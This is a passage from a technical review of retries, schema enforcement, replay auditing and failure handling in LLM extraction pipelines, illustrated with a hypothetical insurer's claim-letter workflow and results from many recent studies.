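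Yuvraj Verma attributes the gap to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it instead of trying another approach. Between 33% and 68% of retries in which the model saw its failed program were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of plain retries. A second family of models showed the same penalty. Across six configurations, the penalty shrank as first attempts improved, presumably because a good model's failed program is closer to a working one. Six configurations are too few to establish a general rule, but the trend suggests that the penalty may be small for current models.

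*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) reports a similar effect in theorem proving, where software checks every step of a proof. A Qwen model did half as well when given its failed proof as when told only that it had failed. DeepSeek-Prover did a quarter as well in the same comparison. Adding the checker's diagnostics recovered only a little of the loss.

Informed and plain retries did equally well with a stronger model. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions from the data of Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The model answered each question three times under each condition. With up to three attempts per answer, both kinds of retry gave 69 exactly correct answers out of 90, and each got 12 answers right that the other got wrong. However, the data are compatible with a difference of about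 12 points in either direction.

The error messages in this test covered only failed safety checks, crashes and badly structured output. Adding a description of the dataset and its codes to the original prompt raised the number of correct answers before any retries from 25 to 46 out of 90.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) gives slightly more support to informed retries. On real bugs in Python projects, a plain retry fixed 29.8% of 181 failures. The confidence intervals for the extra gain from adding a record of the failed attempt run from −2.3 to +19.1 points, so the record may help quite a lot and is unlikely to do much harm.

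These results refine two findings from 2024. Huang and colleagues reported that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they correct themselves without outside information. That finding doesn't apply directly to retries that include a validator's message, because the message is outside information. Olausson and colleagues found that self-repair of code was often no better than drawing new samples. That has held up reasonably well for code, but these studies didn't include the same comparison for schema errors.

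The best kind of retry probably depends on what was wrong with the failed answer. If only the format was wrong, the model should keep most of its previous answer and use the error message to fix the rest. If the whole approach was wrong, as with a faulty program or an illegal move, a fresh attempt is better than revising the old answer. Plain retries did not help at a temperature of zero, where Yuvraj Verma's models returned exactly the same program every time.

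Even an error message that names the broken rule may not get a model to correct its output. In Amit Verma's nine-model study, GPT-4o-mini broke the one unstated rule about identifiers on three attempts in a row, although the error messages quoted the required pattern.

In the insurer's case, an informed retry after a fence error will probably copy the amount from the first answer, whether that was the correct $4,680 or an incorrect $480. A plain retry may correct a wrong amount, but it may also change a correct one. None of these experiments measured how often either happens.

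### Clinical notes on a desktop computer

In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared retries with enforced schemas on the same documents. They asked three small models to improve the wording of 70 anonymised admission notes from a hospital in Taiwan without adding, deleting or changing clinical facts. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Med42, a version of Llama-3-8B further trained on medical text. Each answer had to be a JSON object with four fields.

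Every model processed all the notes three times with the schema only in the prompt, and three times with software that also enforced the schema. The program retried each invalid answer once.

With the schema only in the prompt, Mistral-7B gave 52 to 55 valid first answers per run. The retry produced valid answers for another 2 to 4 notes and left 13 to 15 invalid. It worked at most about one time in four, whereas it should have worked about three times in four if all notes were equally difficult. Ten notes failed both attempts in all three runs. Such persistent failures make the simple retry formula overestimate the success rate. The low temperature of 0.2 probably made repeated failures more likely.

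The notes caused only part of the problem. Mistral-7B's chat format has no separate place for system instructions, so the researchers had put them in the user's message. They tested the effect of this placement on Llama-3-8B, which accepts instructions in either place, by running each note ten times with each arrangement.

| Place of the instructions | Invalid first answers | Still invalid after one retry |
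|---|---|---|
| Separate system message | 12 of 700 | 2 of 700 |
| User's message | 55 of 700 | 35 of 700 |

The retry succeeded on 10 of 12 failures in one arrangement and 20 of 55 in the other, with the same model, notes and instructions. Some failures that seem to be caused by the document are therefore caused by the prompt, and a different prompt could succeed where repeating the same one fails. This is the best support in these studies for using a fallback prompt, but it is indirect, because Yang and colleagues did not try the notes that failed in one arrangement in the other.

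Their validity rates are not comparable with those in the nine-model study, because their program extracted the JSON from the surrounding text before checking it. Llama-3-8B wrote an introduction before the JSON in all 210 answers and used code fences in 167, yet 97% to 99% of its first answers counted as valid. Amit Verma's parser would have rejected all 210. A published first-pass validity rate means little unless the reader knows how the program processed the answers before validating them.

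### Enforced formats and the content of the notes

When the software enforced the schema, all three models gave 70 valid first answers out of 70 in every run, so no retries were needed. For format errors alone, this was a better result than any retry method achieved.

Enforcing the schema did not ensure that the models preserved the notes' content. Yang and colleagues measured the share of numbers in each original note that reappeared in the edited version. With the schema enforced, the median was 70.0% for Mistral-7B, the least reliable model without enforcement, compared with 42.9% for Med42 and 33.3% for Llama-3-8B.

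The models had instructions not to delete clinical facts, but a note that has lost two thirds of its numbers has probably lost some that matter, such as doses or laboratory values. The schema can't detect this, because it requires only that the edited note be text. Not every missing number is an error, since the program also counted numbers like the 19 in "COVID-19", and no clinician reviewed the edited notes.

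Enforcing the schema, rather than only including it in the prompt, seems to have changed the content of Llama-3-8B's notes. The model kept fewer numbers, and its typical note shrank from the length of the original to 85% of it. The other two models showed no clear change. This pattern fits the theory that constrained decoding can distort a model's output most when the model rarely follows the format on its own. Llama-3-8B began every unconstrained answer with an introduction that the schema forbids, while valid answers from the other two never did. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and two models without a clear change provide only a weak comparison.

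The worry about enforced formats dates from 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported that format restrictions made models reason worse even when parse errors were rare. The Taiwanese study doesn't show whether this still holds, because it involves editing instead of reasoning and its models also date from 2024. Amit Verma's nine-model study doesn't show this either, because he left out enforced formats.

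One precaution is to include a field for reasoning in the format. JafariRaviz and colleagues put a free-text field in their schema so that the model could reason before choosing a move, but they did not compare this with a schema that lacked the field. The insurer could similarly ask for a list of all the amounts in the letter before the total. A reviewer could then also check whether the list included the $4,200 for the floor.

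### Whether rescued outputs are correct

Amit Verma did not check whether the rescued answers were correct, and Yang and colleagues measured this only indirectly. Necula comes closer to a direct check by reporting how many retried runs ended with an exactly correct answer. Subtracting the counts for retried runs from the totals gives the figures for answers accepted on the first attempt.

| Type of retry | Correct when accepted on the first attempt | Correct when accepted after a retry |
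|---|---|---|
| Informed | 55 of 70 | 14 of 20 |
| Plain | 59 of 74 | 10 of 13 |
| Both | 114 of 144 (79%) | 24 of 33 (73%) |

The rescued answers were slightly less accurate, but 33 answers are too few to tell whether the difference is real. The data are compatible with rescued answers being more than 20 points less accurate or somewhat more accurate.

The small gap may also be specific to this experiment. When Necula allowed only one attempt with the dataset description, 21 of 90 runs produced no usable output. In 15 of those, the program imported a Python module that the safety checker forbade. That mistake has little to do with the difficulty of the question, so there is no reason to expect the next attempt to be less accurate than usual. In the two-type model of Stroebl and colleagues, by contrast, the tests mostly rejected programs for hard tasks, so accuracy fell sharply after the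 first attempt.

Both kinds of failure probably occur with claim letters. A code fence has almost nothing to do with the letter's content, so an answer recovered after a fence error should be about as accurate as any other. A missing amount is more worrying, since the model may have omitted it because the letter mentions several sums. The insurer would therefore benefit from logging the reason for each rejection and checking accuracy separately for each reason.

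Measuring accuracy also requires a reliable scorer. In Necula's first version of the experiment, the instructions did not specify a format for ranked lists or units, but the scoring program accepted only one format for each. Informed retries gave 48 correct answers out of 90, and 69 after Necula added the missing instructions and reran the experiment. More retries would not have closed this gap, because the pipeline's validator accepted the answers and triggered no further attempts.

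*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) makes part of the same comparison for database queries. GPT-4o-mini translated 500 questions into queries, and a program checked the column names against the real database before running them. The first attempt was correct for 276 questions. As with the code fences, a simple repair in code helped more than asking the model again. Ordinary code fixed predictable naming mistakes and added 22 correct queries, while informed retries, which gave the model a list of the valid columns, added 15.

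Another 174 queries ran without an error but returned the wrong result. Mishra and colleagues report that a further retry, triggered by a mismatch with the known correct result, recovered none of them. A pipeline in normal use would have no correct result to compare against. The researchers do not report how many of the retried queries were among the 174, so the accuracy of the rescued queries is unknown.

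None of these studies measured the accuracy of answers rescued by a fallback prompt. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which tests code that controls robots, uses a design that could help. One condition uses the complete retry prompt from the first attempt. If that prompt works just as well from the start, the pipeline should use it for every task and doesn't need a separate fallback. The paper also gives some models error messages from other failures, which shows whether the content of a message matters.

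The insurer could answer the question for its own letters. It would need about 300 rescued records and 300 first-pass records to detect a ten-point difference in accuracy reliably. If it processes 10,000 letters a day and 80% of the records are valid on the first pass, it would collect enough rescued records within a few hours. The main expense would be paying someone to read 600 letters and compare each one with its record.

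## Repeated-run studies and the limits of replay

Suppose an auditor has the insurer's full record of attempt 3 on the burst-pipe letter, and an anchored hash shows that nobody has changed it since. The auditor may still want to know whether the model really output $480. The obvious check is to replay the logged request by sending it again and comparing the outputs. Replay is a strong test for ordinary software but a much weaker one for a language model, because accurate records often fail it and wrong ones can pass.

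### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why the same prompt often gives different text across runs at a temperature of zero, even though the model always picks the most probable token at that setting.

A model scores each possible next token by adding up long lists of numbers. The computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. If it keeps three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

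The order of the additions varies because a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a common earlier explanation, plays no part, since a server that receives exactly the same batch twice returns exactly the same output. The output looks random to customers because they can't see the rest of the batch. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from that token.

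The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

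Most of these differences are harmless, but some change the final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed these changes.

Batch invariance slowed jobs down considerably at first. In the lab's unoptimised demonstration, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with some improvements. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, adopted the approach. But in January 2026, *LLM-42* found that a single request for deterministic output could cut a server's throughput by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. It suggested that this was why people used deterministic modes mostly for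 debugging and verification.

The slowdown from deterministic generation has since shrunk a lot, at least in research prototypes. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, while their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times. Other prototypes control the batch instead of the arithmetic. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) reports that fixing the shape adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the normal time.

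These methods guarantee a match only if the auditor can rebuild the original set-up. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service for audits by exact re-execution, and the service requires the same model, hardware architecture, prompt, seed and decoding settings. Outputs from Xin and colleagues' system match only within one deployment and one set of tuning values. An insurer could meet these conditions if it ran an open model on its own machines, but it doesn't control the server when it rents a hosted model.

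### What changes on the provider's side

A hosted model can also change between the original call and the replay. In *Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers*, Watter, Engel and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. They warn that a busy provider may silently route a request to a compressed or substituted version of a model. They logged the most specific model name available, but the provider has since retired it, so nobody can send those requests to the same model again.

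The same model can behave differently depending on which company serves it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that served the open model Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference version in tool calling.

Many model names are aliases for whichever version is current. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, called a model as "sonnet" but logged the name it resolved to, claude-sonnet-5. Logging the resolved name is good practice, though the provider could still change the weights behind it.

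Setting a seed does not reliably make a hosted model repeat its answers. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of hosted models that offered a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the provider's configuration. Answers sometimes differed under the same fingerprint and matched under different ones. Models on local hardware with locked weights came much closer to giving the same answer each time.

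Logs sometimes record the wrong settings. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that its logs for Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero, but the program had never sent a temperature, so the models ran at the default. In Alimoğlu's first set-up, a command-line tool could add configuration from the computer it ran on, and two honest answers to the same question were almost as far apart in meaning as answers to unrelated questions. Keeping the full prompt fixed cut the share of honest reruns that the test rejected from 15.6% to 2.2%.

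### Three studies of repeated extraction

How often do answers change in practice? Three studies from 2026 repeated extraction tasks that resemble the insurer's.

Watter and colleagues built a pipeline that fills in descriptions of biomedical datasets, such as the organism, tissue and cell line. They ran six models five times each on identical inputs and compared every pair of runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. If one run gives "mouse, liver, RNA, adult" and another gives "mouse, liver, RNA, 12 weeks", they share three of five distinct entries, so the index is 0.6, even though three of the four entries in each run match.

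The average index ranged from 0.784 to 0.908, depending on the model. The paper describes this as reproducing roughly four fifths to nine tenths of the annotations. That slightly understates the agreement, because two lists of equal length with those scores would share about 88% and 95% of their entries. The pipeline left temperature and seed at the providers' defaults, so some of the variation comes from ordinary sampling.

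In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, Versteeg, De Bruin and colleagues (2026) found much less variation. They used Claude 3 Opus to extract 14 attributes for 60 combinations of medicine and indication from 50 British reports on whether medicines are worth paying for. On a second run, 19 of the 840 values differed. Five differed only in word order or punctuation, and 14 differed in meaning. Of those 14, four concerned the comparator, the treatment the medicine was judged against, and one changed the final recommendation.

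In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), Oami, Okada and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on 36 sepsis studies in three sessions. Each session covered 504 items of background information, such as study design, and 208 items of outcome data, such as deaths.

| Model | Background items consistent across sessions | Outcome items consistent across sessions |
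|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 76.3% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 56.9% |

The researchers used the public chat websites and did not control the model version or temperature, so an update between sessions could explain some of the changes. The paper says the repeats took place two to six weeks after the first session, but also that all the extraction took place within a 16-day period, so it is hard to say how likely that is.

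The three studies can't be ranked because they used different measures and numbers of runs. The more times a model is run, the less likely it is that all its answers will agree. Khatchadourian illustrates this with a model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. The chance that all k runs agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 82% for two runs, 73% for three and 43% for eight.

Two of the studies suggest that values a document gives once, in a standard place, tend to stay the same across runs, while values that require choosing among several candidates change more often. The insurer would probably find that the date of the loss is stable and the amount is not, at least for letters with more than one sum.

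### A trace and a repeatable result

The attempt record described earlier is a trace, which shows what the model produced. Reproducibility is whether the model would produce the same output again. The insurer can have either without the other, such as a complete trace of an answer that will never recur, or a model that reliably repeats its answers but no record of its outputs from March.

Anyone replaying a whole pipeline also has to decide what to compare. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 simulated data problems. All three runs reached the same final decision on 84% of the problems, but they used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, every run ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that alerts a person. For the insurer, two replays could both end at $480, one on the first attempt and one after a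 fallback prompt.

Much of a pipeline is ordinary code, and an auditor can replay that part exactly by using the model's stored answers instead of calling the model again. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records from a system that develops trading strategies, by reusing the model's saved proposals and rerunning the checks. All 44 replayed when the files were organised by stage and linked to each other. None replayed when the auditor, a language model, had the same files without that organisation or had only the final files.

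The insurer's auditor could run the three raw answers through version 7 of the validator, which should reject the first two and accept the third every time. A mismatch would be a warning sign, because neither sampling nor server load can explain it.

Each item in the log makes a different check possible:

| Logged item | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw response | The auditor can read the answer and rerun the validator | Whether the model would give it again |
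| Dated model version | The auditor knows which model to ask | Whether the provider still offers it unchanged |
| Seed | Removes most of the sampling variation if the auditor runs the same model and sampling method | Rounding, routing and updates |
| Retrieved documents | The auditor can resend what the model actually read | Whether the documents were accurate |

Saving a link to a retrieved document is not enough to reproduce the prompt. Some web pages in Watter and colleagues' pipeline contained a new session code on every visit, and that code became part of the prompt.

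A seed is most useful to someone who also has the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues run the logged answer through a trusted copy of the model and check whether it would have picked each token with the same seed. Each check starts from the logged text, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later ones. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched, and about 300 tokens were enough to detect a heavily compressed model almost perfectly. The insurer's answers are only a few dozen tokens long, so it would have to combine answers from many letters. That would test whether the provider was serving the right model, but would provide little evidence about one disputed claim. For a closed model, only the provider could run the check.

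### When the replay gives a different answer

If the auditor resends attempt 3 and gets $4,680, that doesn't show that somebody altered the log. The model may have sampled a different answer, processed the request in a different batch or changed since March. If 1 value in 60 changed its meaning on a rerun, as in Versteeg and colleagues' study, replaying one day's 10,000 letters with three fields each would produce about 500 mismatches without any tampering. The anchored hash is much better evidence about tampering, and it doesn't depend on what the model does today.

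Repeating the replay gives the auditor more evidence but can't rule out a rare answer. If 100 reruns never give $480, the auditor can be 95% confident that the current model gives that answer less than about 3% of the time. The chance could still be 1%, and answers that unlikely are routine in a pipeline that handles 10,000 letters a day. The reruns also provide no evidence about a model that the provider has since replaced.

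Alimoğlu tried to allow for normal variation by accepting a logged answer if its meaning was close enough to the typical rerun. With a fixed limit, the test accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs from different questions. But even with five reruns each, it accepted 27 of 29 confident false answers that a model wrote to the right question, including one that reversed the order of two Civil War battles. Setting each question's limit according to how much its reruns differed caught 19 of the 29.

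The measure compares what two texts are about, so a false answer can score as similar to a true answer to the same question. Records with $480 and $4,680 would probably also score as nearly identical, so the insurer should compare amounts exactly and count how often each appears.

### When the replay gives the same answer

A match between a replayed answer and the logged one is weak evidence that the record is genuine. Someone who invents an entry for a call that never happened can copy the answer from the model, and the entry may then match on replay. A match may also come from the surrounding program instead of the model. Khatchadourian's program inserted a default decision whenever it could not find one in the model's answer, and the logs did not mark these cases, so some of the repeated decisions may have been repeated defaults.

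Agreement between runs is even weaker evidence that the record is correct, because models repeat their mistakes. Versteeg and colleagues' model correctly identified the outcome of the relative effectiveness assessment, which compares a medicine with existing treatments, in 73% of the 60 cases. Only one value for this attribute changed on the second run, so at least 15 of the about 16 errors were repeated.

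In Watter and colleagues' study, runs of the same model also matched each other more closely than they matched annotations that experts had made independently. The F1 score, which for two lists of equal length is the share of entries in common, was about 88% to 95% between runs and 53.0% to 66.5% against the experts. Part of the gap arose because strict scoring counted reasonable near-synonyms as errors.

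A replay of attempt 3 will probably give $480 or $4,200, because the fallback prompt requires a single figure and the letter doesn't include the total. If it gives $480, the auditor will have confirmed the log but learned nothing about the claim. Reading the letter would be faster and would reveal the error.

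## What published pipelines do when every attempt fails

When every attempt on a letter fails to produce a valid record, the program has to store a default value, leave the field empty, drop the letter or hand it to a person. Companies seldom publish this part of their code, but some researchers who send thousands of documents through a model describe their choice in a methods section or an appendix. That choice changes the accuracy they report.

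### Three accuracies from the same outputs

Suppose the insurer tests its pipeline on 1,000 letters. Forty never produce a valid record, and 864 of the other 960 records are correct.

| Treatment of the 40 failures | Correct | Out of | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 864 | 960 | 90.0% |
| Count them as wrong | 864 | 1,000 | 86.4% |
| Insert a default that is right half the time | 884 | 1,000 | 88.4% |

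The model's outputs are the same in every row. The first figure is the accuracy of the records the pipeline produces, which is what the insurer needs if a claims handler deals with the other 40 letters. The second is the share of all letters that the pipeline gets right on its own. The third depends on both the model's accuracy and how often the default happens to be correct.

The differences are large enough to reverse a comparison. If a rival pipeline produces a valid record for every letter and 880 of them are correct, its accuracy is 88.0% however failures are treated. The insurer's pipeline looks better than the rival if the insurer excludes failures, slightly better if it uses the default, and worse if it counts failures as wrong.

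A default is correct for every failed item whose true value matches it. Suppose the field records whether the claimant mentions an injury, and 36 of the 40 failed letters mention none. A default of "no" would then bring the total to 900 correct out of 1,000, or 90.0%, the same accuracy as when the failures are excluded. The pipeline would appear to have handled every letter without losing accuracy.

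### Zeros and missing predictions

*Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of sorting search results with a model. In pointwise scoring, the model rates one document's relevance at a time, on a scale from 0 to 10 in most experiments. In listwise ranking, it sorts 20 documents at once. The program retried each failed call up to three times, two seconds apart. If it still had no valid score for a document, it assigned zero. In listwise ranking, it put any document without a valid rank last in its batch.

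On this scale, zero also means "completely irrelevant", so a stored zero could be either the model's judgment or a failure to answer. Zero is probably right most of the time, because most search results are irrelevant, but when it is wrong, a useful document drops to the bottom of the ranking.

The defaults also probably lowered the results of listwise ranking more often than those of pointwise scoring, because format errors were more frequent in listwise ranking and the model sometimes left documents out of its list. The paper's main finding is that pointwise scoring performs almost as well, with listwise ranking significantly better in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The defaults are unlikely to explain this small gap, since it was also small on most datasets for GPT-4o, whose provider enforced the output format. But they may have contributed a little, because an enforced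 format doesn't guarantee that a list includes every document.

If every attempt failed for a whole query, the researchers left it out of the results file, believing that trec_eval, the standard scoring program, would give a missing query zero. According to the program's help text, it does this only with the option "-c". Otherwise it averages over the queries in the file, so the failed ones are left out of the score.

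*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compares ten language models with 26 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar the texts are. When a language model gave an invalid answer, the researchers made up to two informed retries. If the answer was still invalid, they recorded a null prediction instead of a zero and counted it as incorrect. This happened with fewer than 0.3% of answers.

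The difference between excluding failures and counting them as wrong is the failure rate multiplied by the accuracy on the remaining items. In the insurer's test this is 4% of 90%, or 3.6 points. Here it is below 0.3 points if the failures were spread evenly over the 37 tasks. An uneven spread could make the difference larger, because in the clustering tasks one prompt contains all the documents, so a single failed call lowers the score much more than one failed classification. The best language model beat the best embedding model by only 0.4 points, but excluding its failures could only have widened that lead, and the statistical uncertainty of several points in either direction matters far more than how failures are counted.

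### Excluded answers and excluded models

In *Latency-Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models for Natural-Language Robot Navigation*, Das, Hussain and Nawaz (2026) had models turn instructions such as "Go to the docking station" into coordinates for a simulated robot. The program sent the same prompt up to three times. After a third invalid answer, it logged a failure and sent nothing to the planner, the software that steers the robot. The researchers limited retries because unlimited retries could "mask poor behaviour", while too few would give up on errors that another attempt might fix.

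These exclusions affect the planners' success rate but not the overall success rate. The planners completed 100% of the tasks they received. The overall rate includes format failures, and Mistral-7B scored 94.0% because 15 of the 250 commands never moved the robot.

The 94.0% is still only a loose guide to how often Mistral-7B's first answers were valid. If the same 6% of commands failed every time, first-pass validity was 94%. If all commands were equally hard, each attempt failed about 39% of the time (0.39³ ≈ 0.06), and first-pass validity was only about 61%. The true figure could be anywhere in between. The definition of success is also lenient. A trial counts if it has no collision, timeout or format failure, so one in which the robot drives to the wrong table would seem to qualify.

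Excluding a whole model has a bigger effect than excluding single answers. Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, asked nine models to count and filter rows in tables of emergency department visits. Llama-3.1-8B returned invalid JSON in 96.0% of counting tasks and 99.6% of filtering tasks, so the researchers dropped it from the rest of the analysis. They describe no retries, so these rates are for single attempts. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the failure rates were 32% and 47%, but the researchers excluded those answers too, even though more than half were usable.

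A strict parser could explain much of a rate like 99.6%, because in the Taiwanese study the closely related Llama-3-8B put an introduction before the JSON in every unconstrained answer.

Klang and colleagues left a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, out of their chart of accuracy with code but kept it in the other analyses. When asked to write Python code that filtered the table, it returned invalid JSON in 49 of 50 tasks (98.0%). The omission matters because the study recommends code as the most accurate method. Llama-3.3-70B filtered tables with 85.8% accuracy when it reasoned step by step, the best result of any model without code. With code, its accuracy would have been at most 2% if the researchers had counted format failures as wrong. The recommendation holds for GPT-4o and the Qwen models, but not for Llama-3.3-70B with the same prompt.

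Tang, Priebe and colleagues (2025) disclose their substitutions more fully in *REASONING COMPILER*. Their system asks a model for changes that would make a program run faster. If all the model's suggestions at one step are invalid, the system picks a random valid change instead. They report that this happened in none of the steps with GPT-4o mini, 10.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 17.2% with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

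A random substitute does little harm here because every permitted change preserves the program's results, and the system estimates a change's effect on speed before keeping it. An insurer, by contrast, could not put a random amount into a claim record. The published rates leave out steps where only some of the suggestions were invalid, so they don't measure first-pass validity.

### A fallback record that points back to the first run

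In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a pipeline with a traceable fallback. It addresses a security problem in AI-written code, where models sometimes recommend Python packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of those names on PyPI, the public package index, and wait for someone to install the package.

The pipeline extracts the package names from the model's code and looks them up on PyPI. A classifier then judges whether the existing packages look genuine. If the pipeline rejects a name, it asks the same model again at a higher temperature. After one failed retry, it passes the request to a larger fallback model, which also gets one retry. The log stores the fallback's output as a separate record, marked "fallback", with the identifier of the first model's run.

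The researchers tested it on 300 requests, 105 of which they wrote to provoke invented names.

| Stage | Requests that reached it | Accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, Llama 3.1 8B | 300 | 186 | 62.0% |
| Retry, same model | 114 | 28 | 24.6% |
| Fallback, Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 14 | 16.5% |

In total, the pipeline accepted code for 228 requests, or 76%. A rate limit kept one of the other 72 from reaching the fallback, and Raj and Sahu cautiously count it as a failure. "Accepted" means only that the package names passed, since the researchers did not test whether the code worked.

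The fallback raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, but the experiment can't show whether the larger model was responsible, because Raj and Sahu did not give the smaller model two more attempts at the same requests.

They attribute the low rescue rate to the similarity of the two models, which belong to the same family and often invented the same names. They recommend a fallback from another family but did not test one. This explanation is plausible because Iyengar also found that models tend to fail on the same problems.

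The validator may be another cause. Code that uses Pillow, a popular image library, must import it as PIL. The pipeline can translate import names into package names, but for security reasons it does so only if PyPI has no package with the import name. PyPI does have a separate package called "pil", so the classifier checked that package instead and flagged it 36 times. Five other flagged names, including "faiss" and "skimage", are correct import names of real libraries, and the six together account for 54 of the 179 flags. Some of these flags may have come from installation commands, where "pil" is a mistake. But if the name came from an import statement, the code was right, and a better model would have written the same line and failed the same check.

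The log also seems to leave out the rejected first answers, although Raj and Sahu write that it records every try. It has only 300 lines for the first model, which made 414 attempts, and each line has a retry count and one final response. An auditor can trace a fallback record to the run that failed, but probably can't read what the model first wrote. For the burst-pipe letter, that would be the answer with the correct $4,680.

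### Saving the text for later

A pipeline can also save its input for a later attempt instead of guessing a result. *Cross-interface persistent memory for large language model-assisted radiology research workflows* (Angarita, Acosta Buitrago and Pérez, 2026) describes a tool that keeps notes on software projects and handles no patient data. A researcher pastes in a conversation with a chatbot, and a Claude model summarises it in six fields, including decisions, errors and pending tasks. If the program can't parse the model's JSON, it saves whatever partial data it has and uploads the full conversation to Google Drive.

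Saving the conversation is a sensible last step, because someone can process it again later and no invented value enters the notes. For an audit, the program would also have to keep the malformed answer, since the conversation is the model's input and doesn't show what went wrong.

Angarita and colleagues have not shown that the backup works. Their one reported end-to-end run, on a 558-token conversation, took the normal path, and they did not deliberately cause failures. They mention that a login token expired during testing. The upload to Google Drive needs such a token, so the backup could fail when it is needed. The insurer could avoid this by regularly running a letter that is certain to fail through its pipeline.

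### Valid JSON without the required sections

A pipeline can fail on every item without a format error. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. One prompt contained the whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output was well-formed JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. A program that checked only whether the JSON parsed would have accepted every output without retrying. The next crew might then have seen no pending tasks listed because the model had omitted them.

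The engineers listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value was already in the log, rather than adding retries. More than half of the values were, including times, severity levels and entry numbers, so ordinary code now copies them. The model answers narrower questions, such as which section an entry belongs in, and each answer includes the entry's number. Code then merges the answers with the copied fields. If the model returns a different severity level from the one the operator chose, the program keeps the operator's and logs the difference. Finally, the model links each conclusion to its source entries. Microsoft calls this step the newest and least validated.

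On 15 synthetic logs, the redesign raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. In all the remaining failures, the operator had recorded no system conditions during the shift, which left some required sections empty. The engineers made the program write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. This raised the share to 73%, and similar fixes raised it to 100%. So more than half of the total improvement came from entries written by code, not from better answers by the model.

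An entry like this is a good default if the log is empty, because readers can't mistake it for a lost section. It is riskier if the log has content but the model finds no follow-up tasks in it. The program then records how much material it reviewed and reports that there were none. If the handover note mentioned a leaking valve and the model missed it, the next crew would read that there is nothing to follow up. Microsoft's assurance that readers can always distinguish "nothing to report" from a system failure doesn't cover this case.

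Microsoft checked that the copied fields matched the log, but not whether the model's own judgements were right. The sample is also small. Even if the final version had succeeded on 15 fresh logs, its failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

### Why these cases cannot give a frequency

Case reports show that a practice exists, how it works and how it can go wrong, but not how common it is. These projects are not a random sample of pipelines. They are visible only because their papers describe what happens after a failure, so a program that silently writes zeros would be missing here if its team never reported it. Several of the descriptions above come from appendices, which a search of abstracts would miss.

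Most of these projects are also experiments or prototypes. When every attempt fails, a researcher comparing models still needs a score for the item, whereas an insurer can telephone the claimant. A random sample of published papers would give a better estimate of how often authors report each final step, but measuring how often programs use each one would require reading the code or the logs.

### The minimum to disclose

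A reader can recalculate a result under another treatment of failures if the report discloses four things:

- **First-pass validity.** Without it, a final success rate of 94% can conceal a model that fails on four first attempts out of ten.
- **Attempts per item.** This means the limit and the average, along with what changed between attempts, such as the prompt, the temperature or the model.
- **Outputs by source.** The report should count the outputs from first attempts, retries, fallbacks and defaults separately, with the accuracy of each group if anyone has measured it, since fallback outputs may be much less accurate than the rest.
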